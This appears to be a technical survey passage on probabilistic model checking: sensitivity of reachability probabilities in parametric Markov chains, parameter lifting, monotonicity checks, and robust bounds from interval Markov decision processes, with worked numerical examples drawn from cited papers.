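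These guarantees assume that the true chain is ergodic. A chain learned only from records of a working system may mix quickly but omit a rare transition to permanent failure.

Tkachev and Abate find that in continuous systems, an approximate model can be enough to prove that a region contains no absorbing set, but it can never prove that a region contains one. When there is no absorbing set, the probability of leaving the region within some number of steps exceeds a positive minimum, which small errors cannot cancel. They conclude that if we fit a model purely to data, a negligible change to it can always remove its absorbing sets. Knowledge that a run can stay safe forever must therefore come from another source, such as the physics of the system.

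## Derivatives of reachability probabilities and parametric model checking

In many systems, one unknown number affects several transitions. For example, a single loss rate may determine how likely a protocol is to lose each of its messages. In a parametric Markov chain, the transition probabilities are functions of such unknown numbers, called parameters. Each choice of parameter values gives an ordinary Markov chain, so the reachability probability is also a function of the parameters. Its derivative with respect to each parameter measures how much a small error in that parameter changes the reachability probability.

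If the transition probabilities are polynomials in the parameters and the support stays the same, the reachability probability is a rational function of the parameters, that is, a ratio of two polynomials. This follows from the formula with loop-free choices, which divides one sum of products of transition probabilities by another.

### State elimination

To find the rational function, we can remove the transient states one at a time while preserving the reachability probability from the starting state. Before removing a state s, we look at each pair of transitions that leads from some state i through s to some state j. We add

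P(i, s) P(s, j) / (1 − P(s, s))

to the probability of moving directly from i to j. The division accounts for runs that stay in s for a while before moving on.

The transition probabilities of the machine with good, worn and critical conditions can be written as letters. A good machine becomes worn with probability w and retires with probability u. A worn machine returns to good with probability v and becomes critical with probability x. Otherwise, a good or worn machine stays in its current condition. A critical machine fails with probability y and otherwise returns to worn.

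1. Remove the critical condition. A worn machine now fails directly with probability xy, returns to good with probability v, and otherwise stays worn.
2. Remove the worn condition. A worn machine eventually fails before returning to good with probability xy/(v + xy), so a good machine now fails directly with probability wxy/(v + xy). It still retires with probability u, and otherwise stays good.
3. Only the good condition is left. The machine eventually either fails or retires, so we divide the probability of failing by the sum of the two.

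The result is

h = wxy / (wxy + uv + uxy).

With the original values w = u = 0.1, v = y = 0.5 and x = 0.2, this is 0.01/0.07 = 1/7, as before.

Most chains have much longer formulas. If ten transient states can all move to one another and to an exit, there are 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, loop-free choices, each with its own product. Products combine when transitions share parameters. If the transition probabilities are linear in a single parameter, a chain with 100 transient states needs polynomials with at most 101 terms each, but with ten parameters each polynomial can have 47 trillion terms. Nested fractions are shorter than the written-out sums, but Su, Feng and colleagues (2016, *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters*) report that their worst-case length for n states still grows like n^(log n), faster than any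 polynomial. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016, *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*) write that state elimination can work with millions of states but performs poorly when there are many different parameters.

### All the derivatives from two linear systems

We don't need the whole function to find its slope at one point. The exact error formula from the section on absorption time is ĥ − h = N(Eĥ). As the errors in E shrink, ĥ approaches h, so the derivative with respect to a parameter θ is

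∂h/∂θ = N (∂P/∂θ) h.

For a run that starts in s, moving a small amount of probability from the transition i → k to the transition i → j changes the reachability probability at the rate

N(s, i) × (h(j) − h(k)).

This is the expected number of visits to i multiplied by the difference in danger between the two next states.

The adjoint method avoids solving a new linear system for each parameter, which would be slow with thousands of parameters. It needs only two linear systems. One gives h for all states, and the other, with the matrix transposed, gives the expected visits N(s, i) to every state i from the starting state s. Each derivative is then a product of numbers we already have, or a sum of such products if the parameter occurs in several rows.

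In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute all derivatives by solving one system per parameter. For a model with 80,000 states and 9,831 parameters, computing the result itself took 26 seconds, while computing all derivatives would take about 5,650 seconds, extrapolated from a smaller number of derivatives. Their linear program for finding the parameter with the highest derivative took 348 seconds. But their formula multiplies by the same vector of expected visits for every parameter, so the adjoint trick should give all 9,831 derivatives in little more time than one additional solve.

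### Choosing what to measure next

Suppose we learned the machine's transition probabilities from 350 runs, which contain about 3,000 observations of a good machine, 500 of a worn one and 100 of a critical one. The table shows the derivative of the failure probability with respect to each parameter, and the parameter's standard error. When y changes, the probability of returning to worn changes by the opposite amount, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. For every other parameter, the probability of staying in the same condition changes instead.

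| Transition | Probability | Derivative | Standard error | Derivative × standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to worn (w) | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.0055 | 0.0067 |
| Good to retired (u) | 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.0055 | −0.0067 |
| Worn to good (v) | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.0224 | −0.0046 |
| Worn to critical (x) | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.0179 | 0.0091 |
| Critical to failed (y) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0500 | 0.0102 |

The failure probability is most sensitive to w and u, but we already know these quite accurately. The parameter y contributes the most to the uncertainty because it has the fewest observations, even though its derivative is one of the smallest. If we can test machines in any condition, a hundred more observations of a critical machine would reduce the variance of the estimated failure probability by 15 percent, compared with 7 percent for a worn machine and 1 percent for a good one.

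Combining the three rows gives a standard error of 0.0187 for the failure probability. (The two errors within each row are correlated, so we can't just add their squares.) The fraction of failures in 350 runs has the same standard error, because a chain learned from complete runs reproduces that fraction.

The derivatives don't cover every missing transition. N has no row for retirement, so there is no derivative for a transition from retirement back to service.

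### Derivatives from simulated runs

Some models are too large to store as a matrix, so *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates derivatives by simulation. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities, so the derivative of its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. The method simulates a run, adds up these terms, and records the sum if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the derivative if runs end with probability 1 and have a bounded expected length.

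For y in the machine example, each failing run contributes 1/y for its final step, minus 1/(1 − y) for each return from critical to worn. Failing runs average 2/7 of a return, so the expected value is (1/7) × (2 − 2 × 2/7) = 0.204, which matches the table.

Gall and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated chains. With 100,000 simulated runs, the estimated vector of derivatives differed from the exact one by 5 percent of its length. For chains with about 260,000 states and 100 parameters, a standard exact solver needed more than 200 seconds, and sampling was much faster. Judging by Gall and colleagues' formula, the exact solver seems to treat the parameters one at a time. If so, the adjoint trick would narrow the gap. The method also works with continuous states, for which there is no finite matrix. It is less suitable for rare failures, because only failing runs contribute to the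 estimate. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a million simulated runs would almost certainly include no failures, and the estimate would be 0.

### Condition numbers for uncertain rows

A derivative describes one particular change, but often we know only a limit on the total error in a row. Su and Rosenblum therefore look for the worst change of a given size. They allow only the nonzero entries of a row to vary, and let Δ be the sum of the absolute changes, which is twice our row error. The entries must still sum to 1, so any probability added to one entry has to come from others. For small Δ, the worst change moves Δ/2 from the entry with the smallest derivative to the entry with the largest. The condition number is therefore

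κ = ½ (largest derivative − smallest derivative),

and the reachability probability changes by at most about κΔ. If several rows are uncertain, their contributions add up.

One of their examples is the probability that a frog hopping between four rocks reaches the fourth without landing on the third. The frog starts on a random rock. From the first rock, it hops to rocks 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25, and only these probabilities are uncertain. With their original values, the chance of success is 0.5. The frog is on the first rock an average of 0.625 times before the outcome is settled, and the chance of success from the rocks it can hop to next ranges from 0 to 1, so κ = 0.3125.

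For Δ = 0.004, the predicted limit is 0.00125. Su and Rosenblum tried six changes of this size. Moving 0.002 from rock 3 to rock 4 raised the probability by 0.00125, and the opposite change lowered it by the same amount. Other changes had about half this effect. Taking 0.001 from each of rocks 1 and 2 and adding 0.001 to each of rocks 3 and 4 had no effect, because the frog's chance of success is 0.5 from rocks 1 and 2 and averages 0.5 from rocks 3 and 4.

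In one example of the Zeroconf protocol, a new device picks an address already in use with probability 0.2. It sends up to four messages to check the address, and each gets lost with probability 0.25. If all four are lost, the device keeps the address and causes a collision, which happens with probability 0.000976. The condition number is 0.0078 if the same error affects all four messages. Raising the loss probability by 1.2 percent, from 0.25 to 0.253, increases the collision probability by 0.000048, or 5 percent. The predicted increase is 0.000047.

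### Adding the quadratic term

The exact error formula can also give more accurate estimates than the derivative. Since ĥ = h + NEĥ, we can repeatedly substitute the right-hand side for ĥ, which gives

ĥ = h + NEh + NENEh + …

for small enough errors. The term NEh is the linear estimate, and NENEh is a quadratic correction. Su and colleagues first find the change that is worst to first order. If several changes tie, they choose the one with the most harmful quadratic term. In the worst case, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but there is a shortcut that works for many models.

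They tested both estimates on a circuit that repeats an unreliable logic gate 40 times, modelled by a chain with 6,642 states. When the input signal is correct with probability 0.9, the probability of a particular output is 0.854.

| Input probability | Actual change in output probability | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.884 | −0.127 | −0.108 | −0.128 |
| 0.896 | −0.0283 | −0.0269 | −0.0282 |
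| 0.904 | +0.0256 | +0.0269 | +0.0256 |
| 0.916 | +0.085 | +0.108 | +0.087 |

Computing the linear estimate took 20 milliseconds and the quadratic one 30, compared with 9 for the reachability probability itself. We can also use the condition number to decide how accurately to measure a parameter. To keep the error in the output probability below about 0.01, we would need to know the input probability to within about 0.0015.

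### How far a derivative can be trusted

Su and Rosenblum call their bounds asymptotic, meaning that the prediction becomes accurate as the error goes to 0. This doesn't establish whether a particular error is small enough for the prediction to be accurate. For the gambler's-ruin chain with 101 states, the linear estimate is the one we calculated earlier with h in place of ĥ. Starting from the middle, it is almost exact for a drift of 0.001 (0.55, compared with 0.5498), but it gives 1.0 instead of 0.88 for a drift of 0.01, and 1.5, which is not a valid probability, for 0.02. Adding the quadratic term doesn't help, because it is zero here by symmetry.

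A linear estimate can also be too low, so it is not necessarily an upper bound. From state 90, the probability of ending at 0 is 0.1 without drift. With a drift of 0.01, the linear estimate is 0.28 and the true value is 0.336.

We can turn the derivative into a guarantee by adding a limit on everything the linear estimate leaves out. Subtracting NEh from the exact error NEĥ leaves NE(ĥ − h). By the absorption-time bound, ĥ − h lies between −εT_max and εT_max, where T_max is the longest expected absorption time from any state. Each visit therefore contributes at most ε × 2εT_max, so the linear estimate is off by at most

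2(εT_max)².

For the machine, T_max is 10.6. With a row error of 0.01, the worst linear change is 0.0337 and the bound on the remainder is 0.0225, so the failure probability is at most 0.199. The absorption-time bound alone gives an upper limit of 0.246, and the actual worst value is about 0.180. With a row error of 0.001, the bound on the remainder falls to 0.0002. For the gambler's-ruin chain, the bound on the remainder is 12.5 even at a drift of 0.001. This is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1, although the linear estimate is almost exact. Like the exact formula, this guarantee requires that the perturbed chain add no route to the goal from a state that had none.

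### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting gives bounds that hold for every parameter value in a given range. Quatmann and colleagues explain it with a biased coin that lands on heads with probability x, where x is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the coin is tossed twice, the probability of heads followed by tails is x(1 − x), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25.

Lifting ignores that both tosses use the same coin and gives each state its own value of x. Only the endpoints of the range then matter, because with all other rows fixed, the reachability probability is a ratio of two linear functions of one state's parameter, and such a ratio is monotonic over the range. Each state therefore has two possible rows, one for each endpoint. A chain with a choice of rows is a Markov decision process, so a standard model checker can find its highest and lowest reachability probabilities.

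For the coin, the upper bound is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the lower bound is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. These bounds are correct but loose, because they use different values of x for the two tosses. If we split the range of x into four equal parts, the highest of the four upper bounds is 0.289, which proves that the probability is always below 0.3.

The bounds are exact if the same endpoint is worst in every state. In the gambler's-ruin chain, suppose that the probability of moving down is the same in every state and lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Lifting then gives the exact range for the probability of ending at 0 from the middle, 0.119 to 0.881, without splitting the interval.

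Quatmann and colleagues report that parameter lifting works for models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, and that it quickly determines whether a specification holds for at least 95 percent of the parameter space. Earlier methods could handle only a few thousand states and a few parameters. If the original model is a Markov decision process, lifting turns it into a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the endpoints. Quatmann and colleagues describe this as the first sound and feasible method for parametric Markov decision processes.

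Every range must keep the support unchanged, so lifting can't cover a parameter that might be 0. Splitting also takes a lot of computation with many parameters, since halving the range of each of 20 parameters gives about a million parts. In their survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) mention automated analysis of models with thousands of parameters. But Badings and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than ten parameters when a property has to hold for all values of parameters we can't control. The larger figure probably includes easier problems, such as finding one good set of values.

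Later work reduces the computation needed for each check. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), which has the same main title as the earlier paper, describes how the model checker Storm eliminates states whose transitions don't depend on parameters, then builds the lifted model once and reuses it for every range. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) uses a more precise approximation of the parametric chain and refines it step by step.

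### Monotonicity

We don't need to split a parameter's range if the reachability probability only rises, or only falls, as the parameter increases. To find an upper bound, we then need to check only one end of the range. The machine's failure probability, wxy/(wxy + uv + uxy), rises with w, x and y and falls with u and v. If each parameter can differ from its original value by up to 10 percent, the failure probability is highest, at 0.206, when w, x and y are at their upper limits and u and v are at their lower limits. It is lowest, at 0.095, when all five are at the opposite limits.

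The sign of the derivative shows whether the reachability probability is monotonic in a parameter. Suppose raising the parameter moves probability from next state k to next state j in one or more rows. If j is at least as likely as k to lead to the target in all those rows, for every parameter value in the range, the derivative is never negative. In the coin example, raising x makes success more likely on the first toss but less likely on the second, so x(1 − x) rises until x = 0.5 and then falls.

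Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) report in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* that checking monotonicity exactly is as hard as the original problem. They give a fast test that returns "increasing", "decreasing" or "unknown". Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025), in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, reduce checking monotonicity to checking whether one state's reachability probability is always at least as high as another's. They also merge certain states that have the same reachability probability for all parameter values. This made some existing test models smaller and sped up both monotonicity checks and parameter lifting.

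### Derivatives of worst-case results

When transition probabilities come from data, we may know only an interval for each one. The result for a robust Markov chain is the worst case over these intervals. Badings and colleagues differentiate this worst-case result with respect to the number of observations. The derivative estimates how much one more observation would improve the guarantee.

One example is a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain, each with an unknown probability of slipping. The estimated slipping probabilities give an expected journey of 25.5 steps, while the true expectation is 21.6. The journey time is most sensitive to the slipping probability on the fourth terrain, with a derivative of 23.0, compared with 16.0 for the first. But there are 60 observations of the fourth terrain and 12 of the first. One more observation of the first terrain would lower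 the worst-case journey time by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for the fourth.

They used this rule to learn a grid world with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters, and compared the rule with three others. The first samples all parameters equally, the second samples the parameter with the widest interval, and the third samples the parameter with the largest product of interval width and expected number of visits. The worst-case result approached the true one fastest with the derivative rule. The third rule comes close to the derivative rule but leaves out how much the next states differ in value.

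For a robust chain with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst-case result took 340 seconds. Computing all the derivatives would take another 160 seconds, while finding the largest improvement took 3.5 seconds. With 80,000 states, computing the worst-case result exceeded the one-hour limit.

The worst-case result doesn't always have a derivative. The worst transition probabilities within the intervals depend on how the next states rank by danger, and they can jump when two states swap ranks. Badings and colleagues give a condition under which the derivative exists, and a program can check this condition.

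### Where the best policy changes

The highest and lowest reachability probabilities in a Markov decision process can have kinks as functions of the parameters. For each fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the reachability probability is a smooth function of the parameters as long as the set of transitions with positive probability stays the same. The highest reachability probability is the maximum of these functions at each parameter value, and the lowest is the minimum. Where a different policy becomes optimal, the value stays continuous but its slope can jump.

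Suppose we can shut down a machine, which makes it fail with probability 0.01, or let it continue with a job. In each step of the job, the machine finishes safely with probability 0.1, fails with probability θ, and otherwise carries on. If it continues to the end, it fails with probability θ/(θ + 0.1), which equals 0.01 when θ is about 0.00101. Below that value of θ, shutting down gives the highest failure probability, which is 0.01 for any θ. Above it, continuing does, so the derivative of the highest failure probability with respect to θ jumps from 0 to about 9.8 at that value.

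If the estimate of θ is 0.0009, the highest failure probability is 0.01 and its derivative is 0, so the result looks insensitive to θ. But if the true value is 0.002, the highest failure probability is 0.0196, nearly twice as high. Underestimating this probability is the dangerous error in a safety analysis. A calculation that keeps using the policy that was worst in the estimated model can underestimate it but never overestimate it, because another policy may be worse in the true system.

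At the kink, the highest failure probability has a different slope on each side. Parameter lifting avoids relying on either slope by considering all policies over the whole range of θ. For θ between 0.0005 and 0.002, it gives an upper bound of 0.0196, which is exact here.

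## Interval Markov decision processes and bounds that become uninformative

Parameter lifting requires a formula that links the transition probabilities to a few parameters. If we only have counts of observed transitions, we can instead compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) uses these intervals in place of exact probabilities, so it represents every ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities lie within them. Analyzing it gives a lower and an upper bound on the reachability probability that hold for all of these MDPs. Over a long horizon, the two bounds can be so far apart that they exclude almost no values.

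### From counts to intervals

Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, use the following rule for N samples and a permitted chance of error β. The lower limit is the probability at which a transition would occur at least as often as observed with a chance of only β/(2N). The upper limit is the probability at which it would occur at most as often as observed with the same small chance. For β = 0.01, this gives approximately:

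| Transition occurred in | Interval |
|---|---|
| 25 of 100 samples | 0.11 to 0.44 |
| 3,200 of 12,800 samples | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 0 of 100 samples | 0 to 0.094 |
| 0 of 12,800 samples | 0 to 0.0012 |

A transition that never occurred has a lower limit of 0 but a positive upper limit, whereas frequency estimation would rule it out.

The 99 percent confidence applies to each interval separately. For a guarantee about the whole model, all the intervals must be right, so we divide the 1 percent chance of error among them. This widens the intervals, but even in a model with ten million transitions, the upper limit in the last row rises only from 0.0012 to 0.0024.

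Since each row must sum to 1, the usable range of a transition probability can be narrower than its interval. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an action leads to one of two states, the first with probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and the second with probability between 1/10 and 1. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the second must also lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

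### One update by hand

Ordinary value iteration updates each state's reachability probability from those of its possible next states. Robust value iteration does the same, but at each update it chooses a row of transition probabilities from within the intervals. The row with the lowest result gives the lower bound, and the row with the highest result gives the upper bound. Researchers attribute this choice to an imagined opponent called nature.

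Sorting the next states by value is enough to find the right row. For the lower bound, we give every next state its lower limit. We then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the lowest-value state and raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. For the upper bound, we do the same but start with the highest-value state.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a software package for these calculations and includes a three-state model whose third state is the goal. If we fix one action in each state, the probability of entering the goal in the next step is exactly 0.4 from state 2 and between 0.2 and 0.7 from state 1. The table shows the update that gives the bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from state 1 within two steps.

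| Next state | Allowed probability | Lowest value with one step left | Row for lower bound | Highest value with one step left | Row for upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 (goal) | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |

The lower limits add up to 0.3, which leaves 0.7 to distribute. For the lower bound, state 1 gets 0.5 of this and state 2 gets the other 0.2, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.42. For the upper bound, the goal gets 0.5 and state 1 gets 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88.

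Both bounds approach 1 as the number of steps grows, because the run enters the goal with probability at least 0.2 at every step. Wide intervals therefore don't always produce wide bounds on a long-horizon result.

If there are several actions, we update the bounds for each one, and the policy then selects an action. The calculation is fast even for large models. Mathiesen and colleagues tested 35 models with up to tens of millions of transitions. For the largest, 200 updates took 30 seconds on a graphics card.

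### When the bounds widen

Suppose we know only that the leak in a leak chain lies between 0 and 0.001. The bounds on the failure probability are then 0 and 0.632 after 1,000 steps, and 0 and 1 without a horizon. The interval includes 0, so the model includes both a chain that never fails and chains that are certain to fail eventually.

Intervals well away from 0 can also give wide bounds if absorption takes a long time. In the gambler's-ruin chain with n = 50, if the interval for the probability of moving down is 0.49 to 0.51, the probability of ending at 0 when starting from the middle ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, the same range that parameter lifting gives. An error of 0.01 in a row has little effect on one step, but the effect accumulates over a run, which takes about 2,500 steps when moves up and down are equally likely.

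In both examples, ordinary Markov chains within the intervals attain the two bounds or come arbitrarily close to them, so a better algorithm couldn't narrow the bounds. Narrowing them would require more data or some other knowledge of the system.

### Independent choices in every state

Bounds can also be wide because the interval model, like parameter lifting, lets the probabilities at different steps vary separately even when they depend on the same unknown number. Suppose a failure requires one message to get lost and the next to arrive, and the loss probability θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The failure probability, θ(1 − θ), lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but the interval model's bounds are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

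If the failure requires ten such pairs in a row, the errors multiply:

| | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared θ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 |
| Independent intervals | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,325 |

A set of possible transition probabilities is called rectangular if nature can choose each row independently of the others. Restricting this freedom makes the results less conservative but the problems harder to solve, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains. Value iteration finds the worst row in each state separately, which gives a correct answer only if the choice in one state doesn't limit the choices in others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) credits two earlier papers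 with proving that this method works for rectangular sets. Value iteration also works if the rows for different actions in one state depend on each other, as long as nature chooses independently in different states. Without any such condition, the problem is NP-hard, which *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) confirms with a new proof.

### Choices that change over time

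Nature may choose each row once or choose again at every visit. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) connects these two versions with different uses of intervals. A confidence interval describes a single unknown true probability, so nature should choose it only once. When an interval covers many detailed states merged into one, the probability can differ at each visit.

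For unbounded reachability, the two versions give the same bounds. Weininger and colleagues prove this for interval MDPs, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports it for interval Markov chains, along with a similar result for rewards in rectangular models. Without a horizon, the remaining problem is the same at every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice.

With a finite horizon, the best choice can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose a device fails with probability 0.2 in each step. Otherwise it either carries on or goes to repair, and we know nothing about how the remaining 0.8 divides between the two. The repair takes one step, destroys the device with probability 0.5, and otherwise makes it safe for good. Over three steps, the worst sequence is to carry on after the first step and go to repair after the second. The failure probability is then

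0.2 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.68.

If the division must be the same at every step, the failure probability is at most 0.608. Without a horizon, the maximum failure probability is 1 in both versions, because the device can continue until it fails.

Robust value iteration over a fixed number of steps gives 0.68, which is a valid upper bound for a fixed but unknown division. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes treating the horizon as part of the state. The device after one step and the device after two steps are then separate states, and the bound is higher than necessary because nature can choose a different row for each.

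Properties that depend on the run's history have the same problem. Weininger and colleagues give an example in which a chain produces letters and must repeat the sequence x, y, x, z forever. If the probabilities are fixed, the chain eventually breaks the pattern with probability 1. If nature can change them, it can alternate between y and z after each x, so the chain keeps to the pattern with probability 1. To check the property, we combine the chain with an automaton that tracks the position in the sequence. The states after the first and second x then have separate rows, although they share one row in the original chain.

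### Intervals that include zero

If a transition's interval includes 0, nature can remove the transition by setting its probability to 0. Nature's choices therefore determine which end components exist, which makes value iteration harder to use without a finite horizon.

As we saw, value iteration that stops when the result changes by less than 10⁻⁶ returns a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for a leak of 10⁻⁷, although failure is certain. If the leak is known only to be between 0 and 10⁻⁷, the same stopping rule therefore gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ instead of 1. A lower bound remains valid if the iteration stops too soon, but is lower than necessary. Mathiesen and colleagues' package uses a stopping rule of this kind for unlimited horizons. Its results can therefore safely be used to guarantee that a robot reaches its destination with at least a given probability, but not that a failure probability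 is below a limit.

Starting from above, with a failure probability of 1 in every state, causes a different error. The lower bound for the leak chain stays at 1 after every update, although nature can avoid failure by setting the leak to 0. Algorithms that approach the answer from above therefore need to handle end components first. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, note that this step can take exponential time in general robust models. Earlier methods also assumed that all models in the set have the same support. Gracia and colleagues prove that their value iteration converges to the right answer without this step or assumption, but convergence alone doesn't determine when it is safe to stop.

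Zero lower limits can also change the bounds on temporal-logic properties. Weininger and colleagues study a robot on a grid of six cells, where a force of unknown strength pulls it towards two red cells. The intervals allow the robot to get stuck in one of the white cells. Their bounds are:

| Property | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target cell | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Visit green cells infinitely often and red cells only finitely often | 0 | 0.7 |
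| Visit red cells infinitely often only if also visiting green cells infinitely often | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Getting stuck in the white cell violates the first two properties but satisfies the third. If the probability of leaving this cell were known to be at least some positive number, however small, the robot would eventually leave with probability 1. The lower bound on the probability of reaching the target would then rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

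Weininger and colleagues compute such bounds by turning the interval MDP into a game. After the policy chooses an action, nature chooses one of the extreme rows that the intervals allow. There can be exponentially many of these rows for a single state and action, so the game can be very large. The upper bound for a policy that tries to satisfy the property takes only polynomial time to compute, because nature is then trying to satisfy it too.

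### How wide the bounds are in experiments

Badings and colleagues tested their intervals on a simulated drone that has to reach a goal within 64 time steps while avoiding obstacles in turbulent air. They divided the possible positions and velocities into 25,515 regions and treated each region as a state. They started with 25 samples of the turbulence and doubled the number until they reached 12,800. For each sample size, they computed the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of success, then ran 10,000 simulations to see how often it succeeded. They repeated this with an ordinary MDP that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities.

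The ordinary MDP predicted a higher success probability than its policy achieved in the simulations. The interval MDP's guaranteed success probability was always below the simulated success rate, but it reached the required 0.75 only with 3,200 samples.

Badings and colleagues weaken the formal guarantee by setting the probability of moving to a region to 0 if no sample reaches it, instead of using an interval with a positive upper limit. The number of transitions in the model therefore grew from 9.5 million with 25 samples to 24.0 million with 12,800. The simulations suggest that leaving out transitions did little harm at a threshold of 0.75. It would matter more for showing that the drone hits an obstacle less than once in a million flights, because the missing transitions could cause most of the crashes.

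Badings and colleagues point out that smaller regions represent the system more accurately but take more computation. Smaller regions also leave fewer samples for each interval. Suppose 3,200 samples are spread evenly over ten regions. With the same rule for the intervals, nature can move about a tenth of the probability from the better regions to the worse ones. If we divide the same space into 1,000 regions, each gets about three samples, and the upper limit on its probability is about 0.0065, six times the true value. The lower limits are almost 0, so nature can put all the probability into the worst 15 to 16 percent of the regions. A finer grid can therefore make the bounds worse unless we also collect more data.

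Intervals can be wide even when we know the distribution of the noise. Riccardi and colleagues construct interval MDPs in which each action stands for a range of control inputs. A controller can then choose among these inputs while the system is running, for example to save energy. The intervals have to cover the effects of every input in the range, so a larger range means wider intervals. The table shows the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely, with no limit on the number of steps:

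| System | Single input | Small range | Medium range | Large range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (an object steered by its acceleration) | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.744 |
| Steered car | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.121 |

For the steered car, the large range is only a third wider than the medium one, but the guarantee falls from 0.992 to 0.121. Beyond a certain width, the intervals probably include rows that push the car towards an obstacle or keep it away from the goal, and nature can choose those rows as many times as needed. The car's actual chance of success may have changed much less than the guarantee.

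### Ways to narrow the bounds

If we know which transitions are possible, we can replace their lower limits of 0 with positive numbers. Hahn and colleagues require in their definition that every interval for a possible transition exclude 0. The ratio error between any two chains in the model is then finite, so the ratio bound limits how far apart their reachability probabilities can be.

How much this helps depends on the chain. In the robot example, any positive minimum raises the lower bound to 0.4, because there is only one way out of the white cell. In the two-exit chain, the reachability probability depends on the relative sizes of the two exit probabilities. If both lie between 10⁻⁶ and 0.02, the reachability probability can still be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.99995. If both lie between 0.009 and 0.011, it is between 0.45 and 0.55.

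When several transitions depend on the same unknown number, we can keep it as a shared parameter by using a parametric MDP, which Hahn and colleagues contrast with an interval MDP. We can also keep the interval model and split the parameter's range, as in parameter lifting. For the ten pairs of messages, the highest bound was 3,325 times the lowest. If we analyse θ from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, then take the lowest and highest results overall, this ratio falls to 58. With four parts, it falls to 9.3, while the true ratio is 1.5.

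Another approach limits how many rows can differ from their estimates. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers these uncertainty sets under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". If only two of the twenty messages can have probabilities other than 0.5, the ratio of the bounds is 2.25. This assumption is wrong when the steps share a parameter θ, because an error in θ affects all twenty.

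For systems with continuous states, we can limit how far probability moves instead of limiting each transition separately. Gracia and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability moves and how far. With the version they use and a limit of 0.005, at most 4 percent of the probability can move by 0.025, and at most 1 percent by 0.05. Separate intervals lose this information, so they let probability move from a nearby region to a distant one with no penalty for the distance.

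They compared the two approaches on a vehicle that has to reach a target within 40 steps. The vehicle moves in a square divided into 1,600 regions, each 0.025 wide, and the noise distribution is based on ten samples.

| Type of set | Wasserstein limit | Average gap between bounds | Time to compute the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.005 | 0.05 | 76 seconds |
| Wasserstein | 0.010 | 0.18 | 94 seconds |
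| Wasserstein | 0.015 | 0.33 | 93 seconds |
| Intervals | 0.005 | 0.83 | 3.9 seconds |

For the same uncertainty about the noise, the intervals gave almost uninformative bounds, while the Wasserstein sets gave useful ones but took about 20 times as long. In a different system with strong noise and no time limit, even the Wasserstein bounds were 0.47 apart on average. The average success rate in simulations was 0.802, and the rate for each starting point fell within its bounds. Gracia and colleagues chose the limits in the table themselves, and a limit that guarantees coverage from only ten samples might have to be much larger.

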